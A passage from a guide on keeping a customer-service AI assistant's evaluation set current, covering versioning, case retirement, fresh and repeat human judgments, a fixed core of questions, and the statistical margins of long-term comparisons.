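1. **Versions.** Number each version of the set, and rescore the old assistant after every change.
2. **Retirement.** When a policy changes, update or retire the verdicts that depend on it before the next release test.
3. **Fresh cases.** Each month, have people judge 50 random replies without seeing the automated judge's flags. Use them once to check the current assistant, then move them to the tuning or learning part of the set. Replace some of the frozen questions with unused ones too.
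4. **Repeat judgments.** Every three months, mix 50 old cases into the reviewers' work without marking them. If the new verdicts differ, find out whether the facts, the rules or the reviewers' standards have changed.
5. **An unchanged core.** Keep about 100 questions and their verdicts fixed for comparisons over time, and report that score separately.

At two minutes per reply, judging the fresh cases and the repeats takes a little over two hours a month. After a year, the company will have 600 fresh verdicts, enough to estimate an average error rate of 8% to within about 2 percentage points. Monthly estimates will be much less precise.

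The company should decide in advance when to retire a case. Otherwise, staff may be tempted to remove cases because a new version of the system fails them. Zhang and colleagues set such a rule for their maths problems. They kept the problems private but committed to publishing them in June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95% accuracy. They also held back some extra problems in case the main set leaked.

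### A stable standard or a current one

Reusing the same questions makes slow changes visible. If the company replaced them every month, accuracy could fall by half a point each time without anyone noticing. Fixed questions also prevent staff from making an update look better, even unintentionally, by choosing easier ones.

But a stable set gradually stops measuring what customers need. The assistant could keep scoring 92% on October's questions while giving poor answers about a service the company introduced in January.

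The current set is better for deciding whether to release an update, because the company only needs to know which of two versions is better now and can run both on the same questions. Suppose the old assistant scored 92% on the October set and 88% on the January set, and its replacement scores 91% on the January set. The replacement is three points better on the same questions, even though its score is lower than the old assistant's score in October.

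Long-term comparisons are harder. If the company adds up the differences from 12 monthly comparisons, each with a margin of 3.4 points, the total has a margin of about 12 points. It would do better to keep the October assistant, give it the current policies and compare it directly with the latest version. If the supplier has withdrawn the underlying model, the company has to rely on the unchanged core instead. With 100 questions, the core score has a margin of about 5 points, so it can reveal only a large decline. The score will also be a poor measure of performance on returns if the company has filled the core with questions whose answers never change.
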